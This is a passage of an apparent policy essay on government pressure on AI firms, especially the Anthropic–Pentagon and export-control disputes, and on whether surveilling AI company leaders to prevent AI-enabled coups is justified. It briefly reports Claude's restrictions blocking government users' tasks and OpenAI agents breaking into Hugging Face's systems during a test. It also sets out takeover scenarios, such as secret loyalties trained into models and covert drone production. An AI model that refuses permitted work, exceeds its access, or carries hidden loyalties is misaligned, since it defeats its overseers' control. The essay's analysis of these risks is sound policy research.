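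In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic's criticism had been a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if the company had refused in private, and she found that it had not proved this. In Washington, the majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin had examined the incident that the government cited most often, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

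The judges' decisions only partly followed party lines. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while her two colleagues doubted that a court could second-guess him.

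Nobody can know what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had kept quiet. A company that refused the same terms privately would offer a comparison, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. The breadth of the penalties is easier to judge. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. But banning contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to defence protected no military system, so the ban looks much more like punishment than the loss of the contract does.

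Anthropic got help from the courts faster than the steel companies could have expected in 1962. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after they began. By then more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner had moved a contract to a competitor. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other label, calling the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

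On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

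Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by EFF, a digital rights organisation that supported Anthropic in court, criticises Congress for leaving protection against such surveillance to private contract negotiations. Because another supplier can agree to the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal may have denied the government one product without limiting what it can do to Americans, including the heads of AI companies.

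### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how this reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

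On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order included foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within about five hours.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened earlier that day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports an allegation by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that Amodei had refused to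 fix the jailbreak. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get the same results from other available models. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The government had a serious security reason for acting. Anthropic itself had warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic's choice of organisations to give Mythos to. The government had approved a list of 111, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable was released. But officials reportedly wanted safeguards that were impossible to bypass, and many security experts believe that no developer knows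 how to build these.

Officials' earlier hostility to Anthropic makes a political motive plausible. Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" long before the jailbreak, and *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (Kahn, 2026) lists officials' personal attacks on Amodei. Michael called him a liar with a "God-complex", and Hegseth told Congress that he was "an ideological lunatic". But on 26 June OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. The administration's concern therefore extended beyond a company it disliked, although it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

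On the same day, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would relax the controls on Mythos, two weeks after imposing them. The two sides had reportedly been negotiating a shared method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic also returned Fable to the market, and by November it was selling a newer version. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the controls were on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on powers designed for other kinds of technology.

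Lutnick acted about a day after Jassy's calls. It's unclear whether Jassy expected this. His information was apparently accurate, but an agency that watched AI company leaders might often receive less reliable tips.

### The memorandum about Amodei

In September 2026 a memorandum attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible, began to circulate in the White House. It was written by a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memorandum names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once ran a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. The adviser called these connections "the Anthropic knot".

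In this episode, the politics came without an official security reason. People close to the president told Axios that Amodei was an easy opponent because of his politics and his warnings about AI, and the congressional elections were six weeks away. Political advisers are entitled to criticise a powerful businessman, and Democrats and technology executives criticise effective altruism too. The company has tried for some time to distance itself from the movement, and Amodei denies being a member.

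The memorandum resembles an FBI name check in that it gathers a person's associations, includes his family, and places them beside unpopular ideas, such as legal rights for "digital minds", without directly claiming that he holds those ideas. The important difference is that nothing in the published extracts appears to come from government files. If the FBI had been collecting information on Amodei to guard against a coup, the author would have had an obvious reason to ask a friendly official for it. It is unclear whether the memorandum influenced any government decision.

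### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and change how the company designs its models.

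The official reason is credible. The FTC may investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that promises safe products while its systems cause harm might be deceiving customers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. The inquiry covers OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic, which makes it look less suspicious than an inquiry into Anthropic alone. It began in the summer, before the September memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have caused it.

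The grounds for suspecting politics are weaker. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which left no commissioner from the other party to object to an improper inquiry or expose it. That shows how a president could misuse the FTC, but it isn't evidence that he chose these targets. It would help to see the text of the demands, the agency's internal discussions, and how it treats companies with similar incidents but better political connections.

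Executives at least know about an FTC demand for information and can contest it in court. The FTC may still learn a great deal about how a company's leaders make decisions, which is information that an agency monitoring them would want.

### China's controls on founders and staff

China's government more directly restricts the movements of people who work on AI. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them for leverage in negotiations. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports.

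An *exit ban* stops someone from leaving the country, and China can impose one without charging the person with a crime. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that China had barred two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to the American company Meta. Many governments review foreign purchases of sensitive technology, but confining the founders also gave officials power over the people who would have to agree to undo the sale. The reporting relies largely on unnamed sources and suggests that the government is trying to keep technology and skilled people in China more than to punish political opponents.

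Jack Ma's case is closer to political punishment. Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days officials summoned him and stopped what would have been the largest stock market launch in history, that of his financial technology company, Ant Group. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and he gave up control of Ant in 2023.

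Regulators had reason to worry about Ant. It arranged a huge number of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk, and officials were already preparing stricter rules. Yet they had let its stock market listing go ahead until its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The speech probably affected the timing and severity of what followed, though nobody outside the leadership knows how much.

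### The effect on what leaders say

Ma is the clearest example of a technology leader who became quieter. He returned to public view in January 2021 in a short video for rural teachers, and he has since avoided public criticism of regulators. The effect on China's AI founders is harder to measure. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, but he was already private before his company became famous.

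Official pressure has not silenced Anthropic. It sued the government, and Amodei kept speaking about AI policy, including in front of Trump at the G7 summit in France that June. In September the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, also called for slower AI development, even though Trump's allies were attacking such warnings. Leaders of large American companies evidently still feel able to disagree with the administration, at least on this subject.

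There is some evidence of fear among government contractors and people who work in AI. In court, the contractors' trade associations said their members worried they could face similar measures without warning. Thirty-eight people who work at leading AI companies argued that the penalties would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Both groups supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm, but the government did not dispute that its actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

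OpenAI's Sam Altman said nothing publicly about the export controls in the days after Lutnick's order. He may have been afraid of the administration, or content to see a competitor in trouble. Kahn describes Anthropic as unusual among large technology companies in refusing to flatter the White House, which suggests that other chief executives have decided friendliness is good for business. Seeing what happened to Anthropic is enough to persuade such leaders, without any personal threat.

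### Whether democracies spy on AI company leaders

News accounts of the American disputes describe meetings, emails, public attacks and a tip from an investor, but no wiretap, informant or secret file on Amodei or any other AI company leader. This is only weak evidence that no such surveillance took place, since the FBI wiretapped Morton Halperin and Martin Luther King for years before the public found out.

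Most known intelligence work around AI companies treats them as victims. In 2024, for example, prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing the company's AI secrets while working with Chinese firms. In a case closer to monitoring a leader, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that federal agencies had tracked foreign nationals who visited the properties of Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. The tracking took place in 2022 and 2023, and the agencies suspected that some of the visitors were trying to influence him. The visitors were the reported targets, and the inquiry apparently led to no charges. But agents who track a businessman's visitors also learn whom he meets, as the FBI learned about members of Congress by listening to foreign embassies.

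The government also holds personal information that company leaders have given it openly. When a company seeks clearance for classified work, its most senior manager normally needs a personal clearance too, which involves disclosing relatives, finances and foreign contacts. The government therefore probably has a detailed background file on the head of any AI company with such a clearance. This vetting is routine and the leader consents to it, but an official could still use the file to embarrass or exclude the leader, as Lewis Strauss excluded Robert Oppenheimer.

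The Pentagon's court file on Anthropic also shows how an agency can use a leader's opinions against a company without spying. It contains a long essay that Amodei published in January 2026, an interview he gave to the *New York Times*, and a press report of a message he sent to his staff criticising the department. Government lawyers used the message to help justify the risk label, but Lin noted in her order that the report appeared the day after Hegseth made his decision.

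### When companies influence the watchers

An agency that monitors AI companies could also become too friendly with them. Many AI companies employ people who used to run the intelligence agencies. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board. The following year Anthropic created a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. The companies need people who understand foreign espionage, and an experienced official may be well placed to tell a chief executive that a plan is illegal.

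Officials who hope to work for an AI company have a reason not to offend it. An investigator in that position might accept the company's innocent explanation too quickly, or direct attention towards a rival. Former officials also know which warning signs agencies look for, and a plotter could use that knowledge to avoid showing them. Public evidence is lacking that any of this has happened at an AI company. A waiting period between leaving government and joining a company would reduce the danger without permanently preventing companies from hiring former officials.

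Governments can also influence company leaders through the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on technology. They included OpenAI's chief product officer and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. An agency looking for company leaders with military contacts would now find some whom the army had recruited.

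Agencies may come to depend on a company's products as well as its people. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a security risk. An agency that relies on a company's AI for its daily work would risk disrupting that work if it accused the company's leaders, and it might use the company's system to analyse the evidence about them.

Companies can also try to get the state to act against their critics. They have legitimate reasons to tell the police about threats to their staff and data centres, and to receive warnings in return, but they may also describe ordinary opponents as threats. During the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, the pipeline's owner hired the security company TigerSwan. Documents published by *The Intercept* show that TigerSwan compared the protesters to jihadist fighters and shared intelligence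 about them with the police. Some protesters had damaged property, but most were peaceful.

AI companies already want information about the people who campaign against them. In 2025 OpenAI, which Musk was suing, subpoenaed several charities that had criticised it, to find out whether he was funding them. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode. It demanded his private messages about a California AI safety law. OpenAI had a reason to ask about Musk's role, and Calvin could object in court. If an AI company could get such information through a confidential exchange with the police, its critics might never find out. An agency set up to watch AI company leaders would be especially useful to a company seeking such an exchange, because it would already be in regular contact with the companies and hold information about their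 rivals.

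## How often monitoring finds real plots and when it is worth the risk

Monitoring AI company leaders could be justified, despite the danger of abuse, if it stopped coups often enough. The largest American test of such surveillance was the FBI's search for people who wanted to overthrow the government. By its own inflated count, the FBI conducted more than 500,000 "subversive" investigations between 1960 and 1974. Yet the Church Committee found that prosecutors had brought no cases since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating overthrow, the main legal basis for these investigations. An FBI official could not recall the bureau referring such a case to a grand jury since the 1950s.

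The Supreme Court's 1957 Smith Act rulings explain part of this, because they required prosecutors to prove that someone had urged others to act, not merely taught revolution as an idea. But a developed plan to seize the government by force was still a serious crime, and in all those years the FBI did not produce one that prosecutors took to court.

### What the investigations found

A fairer measure counts every kind of crime, since people who plot against a government may also break other laws. In the 797 cases on individuals that GAO sampled from 1974, the FBI referred 24 people for prosecution. Prosecutors charged ten of them and won eight convictions. One man had bombed a theatre, and the FBI had supplied the information that led to his arrest. Others had lied on a passport application or committed forgery. None of the 24 referrals involved the internal security laws under which the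 FBI was investigating them. GAO estimated from this sample that 1.3 per cent of 17,528 investigations of individuals had led to a conviction, give or take one percentage point.

The FBI also rarely learned of planned activities in advance, doing so in 17 of the 797 cases, or about 2 per cent. These cases contained 29 warnings, at least 15 of which concerned something apparently illegal or violent, such as an ambush of police officers. Another warning was that students planned to embarrass a foreign ambassador by asking questions during a campus visit. GAO could seldom find out what happened after a warning, and for an alleged conspiracy to blow up a bridge, its auditors noted only that the bridge was still standing.

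The FBI objected that most of its useful intelligence was in files on groups rather than individuals. GAO had also sampled 101 files of other kinds, mostly on organisations, and these contained more warnings. But only 14 of the 119 activities they revealed in advance were potentially violent, and the rest were events such as speeches and demonstrations. The objection may still have some merit, because the FBI refused to show the auditors its periodic reports on organisations. GAO replied that the bureau should have provided the reports if it thought they would change the result.

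### What prosecutions miss

A conviction rate leaves out plots that the police stop early. The Church Committee credited informants with exposing a plan to dynamite two city blocks and another to ambush police, and the authorities prevented both. In another case, the Secret Service asked the FBI to check the names of people who wanted press passes for a foreign leader's visit. One of them had been involved with violent groups, and a search then uncovered weapons and a plot to assassinate the leader. The FBI told GAO that lives may have been saved and that percentages did not adequately measure this. That is a reasonable point, since preventing one massacre could justify many fruitless inquiries.

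However, none of these plots was a plan to take over the government. They depended on weapons, explosives or known violent associates, which informants and file searches are good at finding. An AI-enabled coup might involve none of those until very late.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. GAO acknowledged that nobody could rule out that constant surveillance had stopped revolutionary groups from reaching their goals. But the same argument could defend any surveillance. The FBI investigated the NAACP for 25 years, and nobody would credit those investigations with preventing the NAACP from overthrowing the government.

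Between June 1975 and June 1977, the FBI cut its pending domestic intelligence matters from 9,814 to 642, according to GAO's follow-up audit, and its informants in this field from about 1,100 to about 100. None of the groups it stopped watching went on to threaten the survival of the government. This suggests that surveillance had not been preventing a revolution, although the protest movements were already fading.

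The follow-up audit also shows that better targeting does not necessarily reveal many more plots. Under the new guidelines, the FBI confirmed that a suspect was a leader or member of a group, or prone to violence, in 72 per cent of sampled cases, up from an estimated 44 per cent in the first audit. But only 10 of the whole sample of 319 cases, or 3 per cent, produced a tangible result, such as warning of a violent act or evidence for a criminal inquiry. Some of those results were valuable, including help in convicting bombers and a warning that let police protect a state official's relative from kidnapping.

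### Why most alarms would be false

A coup by the head of an AI company would be much rarer than a bombing, and this creates a mathematical problem for anyone trying to detect it. Suppose that an agency watches 100 company leaders and senior staff. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works:

- In any year, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of plotting a coup.
- Monitoring flags 80 per cent of plotters.
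- Monitoring also flags 2 per cent of innocent people each year.

On average, one plotter would emerge among the 100 people every 100 years. Monitoring would catch 80 per cent of plotters, or one every 125 years. Each year it would also flag 2 per cent of the innocent people, or about two of them. The agency would therefore investigate about 250 innocent people for every plotter it caught.

If *p* is the chance that a person is plotting, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *p × d* divided by (*p × d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). The number of people watched does not appear in the formula, so watching fewer leaders would produce fewer false alarms without making any one alarm more likely to be true. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

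| Assumption changed | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 2 | 1 in 250 |
| Monitoring catches every plotter | 0.01 | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Monitoring catches one plotter in five | 0.002 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of plotting | 0.08 | 2 | 1 in 26 |
| Each person has a 1 in 100 chance of plotting | 0.8 | 2 | 2 in 7 |
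| Monitoring flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people | 0.008 | 0.1 | 1 in 14 |
| Monitoring flags 10 per cent of innocent people | 0.008 | 10 | 1 in 1,250 |

Even detecting every plotter would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because most alarms would still come from innocent people, who far outnumber plotters. That share depends mainly on the false alarm rate and on how likely each person was to be plotting before the monitoring began. If an agency monitored only people against whom it already had specific evidence (a predicate), the chance that each was plotting might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and its alarms would be worth investigating. The FBI's record fits this pattern, since the bureau confirmed its suspicions far more often when a case began with strong evidence.

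A false alarm rate of 2 per cent a year is probably too low, since most large AI companies would show the likely warning signs. Even at that rate, an innocent leader would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. The calculation also treats false alarms as random, but an agency that wanted to investigate a critic of the president could choose to take a weak sign seriously.

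Officials can also do harm by acting on a false alarm. James Ahern, the police chief of New Haven, Connecticut, told the Church Committee about FBI reports that led the government to station federal troops near his city. He said they consisted almost entirely of unevaluated rumours and threats, many of which he had already seen. Together they seemed to warn of an "impending holocaust". A president who received reports of that quality about an AI company might seize its data centres or arrest its founder.

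### What a second test would change

An agency could reduce false alarms by checking every alarm with a second test. Suppose the second test is as good as the first and its mistakes are *independent*, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. The second test would wrongly confirm 2 per cent of the two false alarms a year, leaving one every 25 years. About one in seven of the remaining alarms would be true, compared with one in 250 before.

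The second test also lets more plotters escape. Each test misses 20 per cent of them, so the two together miss 36 per cent. With a third test, 86 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true, but the three tests would miss nearly half of all plotters. An agency could reasonably accept missing that many if an alarm led to a founder's arrest, but not if it led only to a closer look at the company's access logs.

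Most of the improvement disappears if the tests are wrong about the same people. If half of the innocent people who failed the first test also failed the second, there would still be one false alarm a year, and only about one alarm in 160 would be true. A wiretap and an informant can easily produce the same false alarm, because both may pick up the same office rumour. In New Haven the local police had in effect carried out a second test. Their intelligence officers had dismissed many of the rumours long before, but the FBI sent them to the president anyway. Ahern said the rumours had gained undeserved credibility on the way to Washington.

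A second test is more likely to be independent if it examines the AI system instead of the person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, suggested using one superhuman AI to audit another that a different developer had built. There would be no particular reason to expect that somebody had corrupted both. An AI from the suspect company would be a poor auditor, because it could have the same hidden loyalty as the system it was auditing. Davidson's idea also assumes that the auditing system reliably does what its developers intend, which is an unsolved problem.

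### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

Whether monitoring is worth the risk depends on how likely a company coup is, and the available estimates are rough. In July 2025, the host of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the next 30 years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He put the risk at around 2 per cent if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends.

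Davidson explained his reasoning in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), where he called the 10 per cent "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their chief executives would try to increase their own influence. He thought it less likely that someone would do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, and that the plan would then work technically. He suggested a chance of about 40 per cent for each of these last two steps, which gives 16 per cent for both, and treated this as roughly in the same range as 10. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch and he might need to add the two chances together.

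The estimate is therefore an informed guess about all AI-enabled coups, whether by presidents or companies. Davidson did not give separate estimates for the two, and records of past coups cannot provide them either.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, gives a separate estimate for the government side. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Suppose for simplicity that the eight countries face equal and independent risks. Each would then have about a 12 per cent chance, or about 0.9 per cent a year. This is higher than Davidson's estimate, which works out at 0.35 per cent a year, but the two measure different things. The survey figure covers any decline into authoritarian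 rule, sudden or gradual, and assumes rapid progress. Without that assumption, the median expert expected little change.

### Comparing the two risks

Monitoring would reduce the risk of a company coup but might increase the risk of a self-coup. If the two would be equally bad, monitoring is worthwhile only if it reduces the first risk by more than it increases the second.

If we assume that companies account for a third of Davidson's 0.35 per cent yearly risk of a coup, and that monitoring would stop a quarter of their coups, then monitoring would lower the yearly risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,400. If it also raised the yearly risk of a self-coup by more than that, the country would be safer without it.

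Nobody can estimate a chance of one in 3,400 directly, so it helps to express it as a proportion of the existing risk of a self-coup. If the executive accounts for the other two-thirds of the risk, the chance of an AI-enabled self-coup is 0.23 per cent a year. Adding 0.03 percentage points would make it an eighth more likely. This proportion depends on the other two assumptions but hardly at all on Davidson's total, since halving the total would halve both the risk that monitoring removes and the risk of a self-coup.

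| Companies' share of the risk | Share of company coups that monitoring stops | Break-even increase in yearly self-coup risk | The same increase as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One quarter | 0.03 points | 13 per cent |
| One third | One twentieth | 0.006 points | 2.5 per cent |
| One tenth | One quarter | 0.009 points | 3 per cent |
| One half | One quarter | 0.04 points | 25 per cent |
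| Two thirds | One half | 0.12 points | 100 per cent |

Someone who believes that companies are the main danger and that surveillance works well should accept monitoring even if it doubles the risk of a self-coup. If the programme is less effective, or companies pose a smaller danger, a 3 per cent increase in that risk would be enough to make monitoring harmful.

An agency could plausibly make a self-coup an eighth more likely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the group with the best chance of seizing power would combine a political organisation with the company that runs the most advanced AI. Davidson agreed, because politicians have legitimacy while the company has money and the AI itself. A president who held a damaging file on a chief executive could force the company into such an alliance. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which a founder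 with something to hide would have found much harder to do. No data exist on how much such a file would raise the risk, but South Korea's counterintelligence command shows that such an agency can take a direct part in a self-coup.

### Whether the two coups would be equally bad

The break-even figure would halve to about 0.015 points a year if a self-coup did twice as much harm as a company coup, and double to 0.06 points if a self-coup did half as much.

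In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson thought an AI-enabled coup would be less bad if it put ten people in power rather than one, since they would have to compromise. He also expected company chiefs to govern more competently than heads of state, which would make a company coup slightly less harmful, but a competent dictator might be harder to remove. A self-coup by a head of state might instead be the less harmful kind, because a country may be able to reverse it, as South Korea did. However, a president with an army of loyal robots would not depend on reluctant soldiers. Treating company coups and self-coups as equally bad seems reasonable given how little anyone knows.

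The comparison does not account for the ways monitoring can harm innocent people and discourage criticism of the president even if nobody ever attempts a coup. These harms are less severe than a dictatorship but much more likely, so the real break-even point is lower than the one in the table.

### Plots that are too small or too fast

Monitoring might stop fewer than the assumed quarter of company coups. If it detected 80 per cent of them, officials would have to act successfully on nearly a third of the true alarms to stop a quarter. They might not manage this after years in which almost every alarm had been false.

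The detection rate could be far lower. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson described a scenario in which a company's factories appear to make industrial robots but secretly produce small military drones. Since AI would run the factories, hardly anyone would need to know. The drones might only have to seize a few symbolic targets and threaten anyone who resisted. If a leader had instead planted a secret loyalty in an early AI system, the conspirators might have nothing left to discuss by the time an agency began listening several years later.

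The plotter might not be on the agency's list. Davidson told AXRP that the staff best placed to insert a secret loyalty are probably those who do the final training that gives a model its goals and personality. Stix and colleagues also count people who have gained access to a system without permission as possible plotters. An agency could watch 1,000 employees instead of 100 leaders, but at the same false alarm rate it would flag about 20 innocent people a year.

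Investigators might also be too slow. Asked about the next five years, Davidson would not give a number but said he could not rule out a very fast scenario. In that scenario, AI might automate AI research after three years and become superintelligent under a few people's control a year later, with a takeover the year after that. An FBI inquiry could easily last that long, since the wiretap on Morton Halperin alone lasted 21 months.

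The yearly average is misleading if the danger is concentrated in a short period. If the whole 10 per cent fell within five years, the risk in those years would be about 2.1 per cent a year, and the break-even figure would rise to about 0.17 points. This strengthens the case for a temporary programme, though a president would also have access to more powerful AI in those years. The files would also remain after the danger from companies had passed, and a later president could use them.

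Plotters would face some of these difficulties too. Davidson told AXRP that the armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than a single general one. A company's model would have to help design many of them and leave each one open to its control, while military contractors checked the designs and looked for Chinese interference. He thought this might be too hard. If so, companies would account for less of the risk, and monitoring would prevent less.

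### The case for trusting the executive

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would object to limiting a president's powers on the basis of such uncertain calculations. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments must trade some liberty for security when a threat grows. They think judges and legislators should defer to the executive during an emergency because it has more information and can act quickly and in secret. They accept that the executive will make mistakes, but see no reason to think that judges would make fewer.

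They also reject the idea that emergency powers only grow, since governments have often given them up once the danger passed. The fall in FBI investigations after 1973 gives this argument some support. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents today more than law does, and that Americans exaggerate the danger of tyranny.

This argument is strongest when there is specific evidence of a plot in progress. If a company's systems were breaking into military networks, a president might have only hours to disconnect its data centres, and a court could review the decision afterwards. Someone who opposes routine surveillance of company leaders could still support giving the president that power.

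The argument for deferring to the executive is much weaker for a standing programme of surveillance. Deference makes sense if the executive is trying to protect the country and might merely misjudge how much liberty to give up. But here the president is also a possible plotter, and may benefit personally from wrongly watching an opponent. The executive would have the best information about company leaders only because its own agency had collected it, so judges and legislators would be relying on one possible plotter's account of another.

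The political limits that Posner and Vermeule trust are also least effective here. Voters cannot punish a president for surveillance they do not know about, and they did not know about the 17 wiretaps when they re-elected Nixon in 1972. After a successful self-coup, they would also lose the elections in which they could punish him.

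## Designs for oversight that leave less room for political abuse

Congress could reduce the danger of monitoring company leaders by writing rules to prevent the specific failures of earlier programmes. It could also direct inspectors to examine the companies' AI systems, and allow monitoring of the leaders only if an inspection produced evidence against them.

### A rule for each failure

The Church Committee ended its 1976 report with 96 recommendations. Many of them address failures that a programme for AI companies could repeat.

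| Past failure | Possible rule for AI companies | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Vague purpose | A closed list of prohibited acts | Limit domestic security work to crimes, terrorism and hostile foreign intelligence |
| Weak predicate | A judge's warrant before agents target a named person | Warrants for wiretaps, mail opening and break-ins |
| Free dissemination | No personal or political information to the White House | No dissemination for political purposes |
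| Covert action | A complete ban | No interference with lawful speech or association |
| One master | Reports to both parties, and access logs the agency cannot alter | Closer oversight by Congress and the Attorney General |
| Secrecy without end | Later notice to the target, and an expiry date | Time limits, wider access to files and a broader right to sue |

A closed list would name the acts that justify an investigation, and agents could investigate nothing else. It might include secretly training a model to favour one person, falsifying a model's access logs, and building armed drones without permission. The list would need to cover company leaders as well as presidents and generals, who are also likely plotters. A plotter would look for an act that Congress had left out, so the list would need regular updates. But agents could not stretch the list to cover a critic's opinions, as they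 stretched the word "subversive".

The committee's rules for preventing violence would not have covered an AI plot. The committee wanted to let the FBI investigate before a crime only if it had specific information that someone would soon engage in terrorism or hostile foreign intelligence. An inquiry into an allegation could last 30 days, or up to 90 if the Attorney General agreed. A full investigation would require reasonable suspicion and normally end within a year. The committee defined terrorism as violent or dangerous acts, and secretly training a model endangers nobody at first. The FBI could therefore have investigated at that stage only if Congress had banned the training itself.

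The committee would have let the Attorney General approve the use of informants without a judge. The president can dismiss the Attorney General, so a programme aimed at the president's possible rivals would need a judge's approval earlier, before an agent opens a file on a named leader. The FBI can now start an assessment without that approval. The errors in the Carter Page applications suggest the judge should also hear from someone besides the agents. The FISA court can already appoint outside lawyers in some cases, and a similar lawyer could argue against each application to target a company leader. This would slow agents down, and they would sometimes lose a real lead.

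The committee's ban on political dissemination depended on the official's purpose, which is easy to disguise. When Johnson asked about Anna Chennault, he had both a security reason and an electoral one. A rule limiting what information the agency may share would be easier to enforce. The agency would be allowed to tell the president that a model had a hidden loyalty and which military systems used it, but not to pass on the company leader's donations, marital problems or conversations with lawyers, whatever reason the president gave. Hoover's report on Clark Clifford's magazine article would clearly have broken this rule. An official could still read a file to an aide over the telephone, so the rule would need criminal penalties, which the committee also wanted for intelligence abuses.

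The state would lose very little by banning covert action, because it can stop a dangerous model openly by going to court, canceling a contract or disconnecting the system. Agents could still do similar damage openly, for instance by questioning investors about a founder, and that is harder to prevent. The committee proposed forbidding agents from using interviews or obvious surveillance to intimidate people. Congress could also require agents to get a judge's permission before approaching a leader's investors, customers or directors.

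Reports to both parties help only if the agency cannot hide what it did, and presidential aides repeatedly asked the FBI to leave no record. A database can automatically log each time someone opens a file, and each log entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who changed an old entry would have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the altered log would no longer match the copies sent each day to a court and to both parties' staff on the intelligence committees. This would expose tampering, but it would not record what officials said in conversation.

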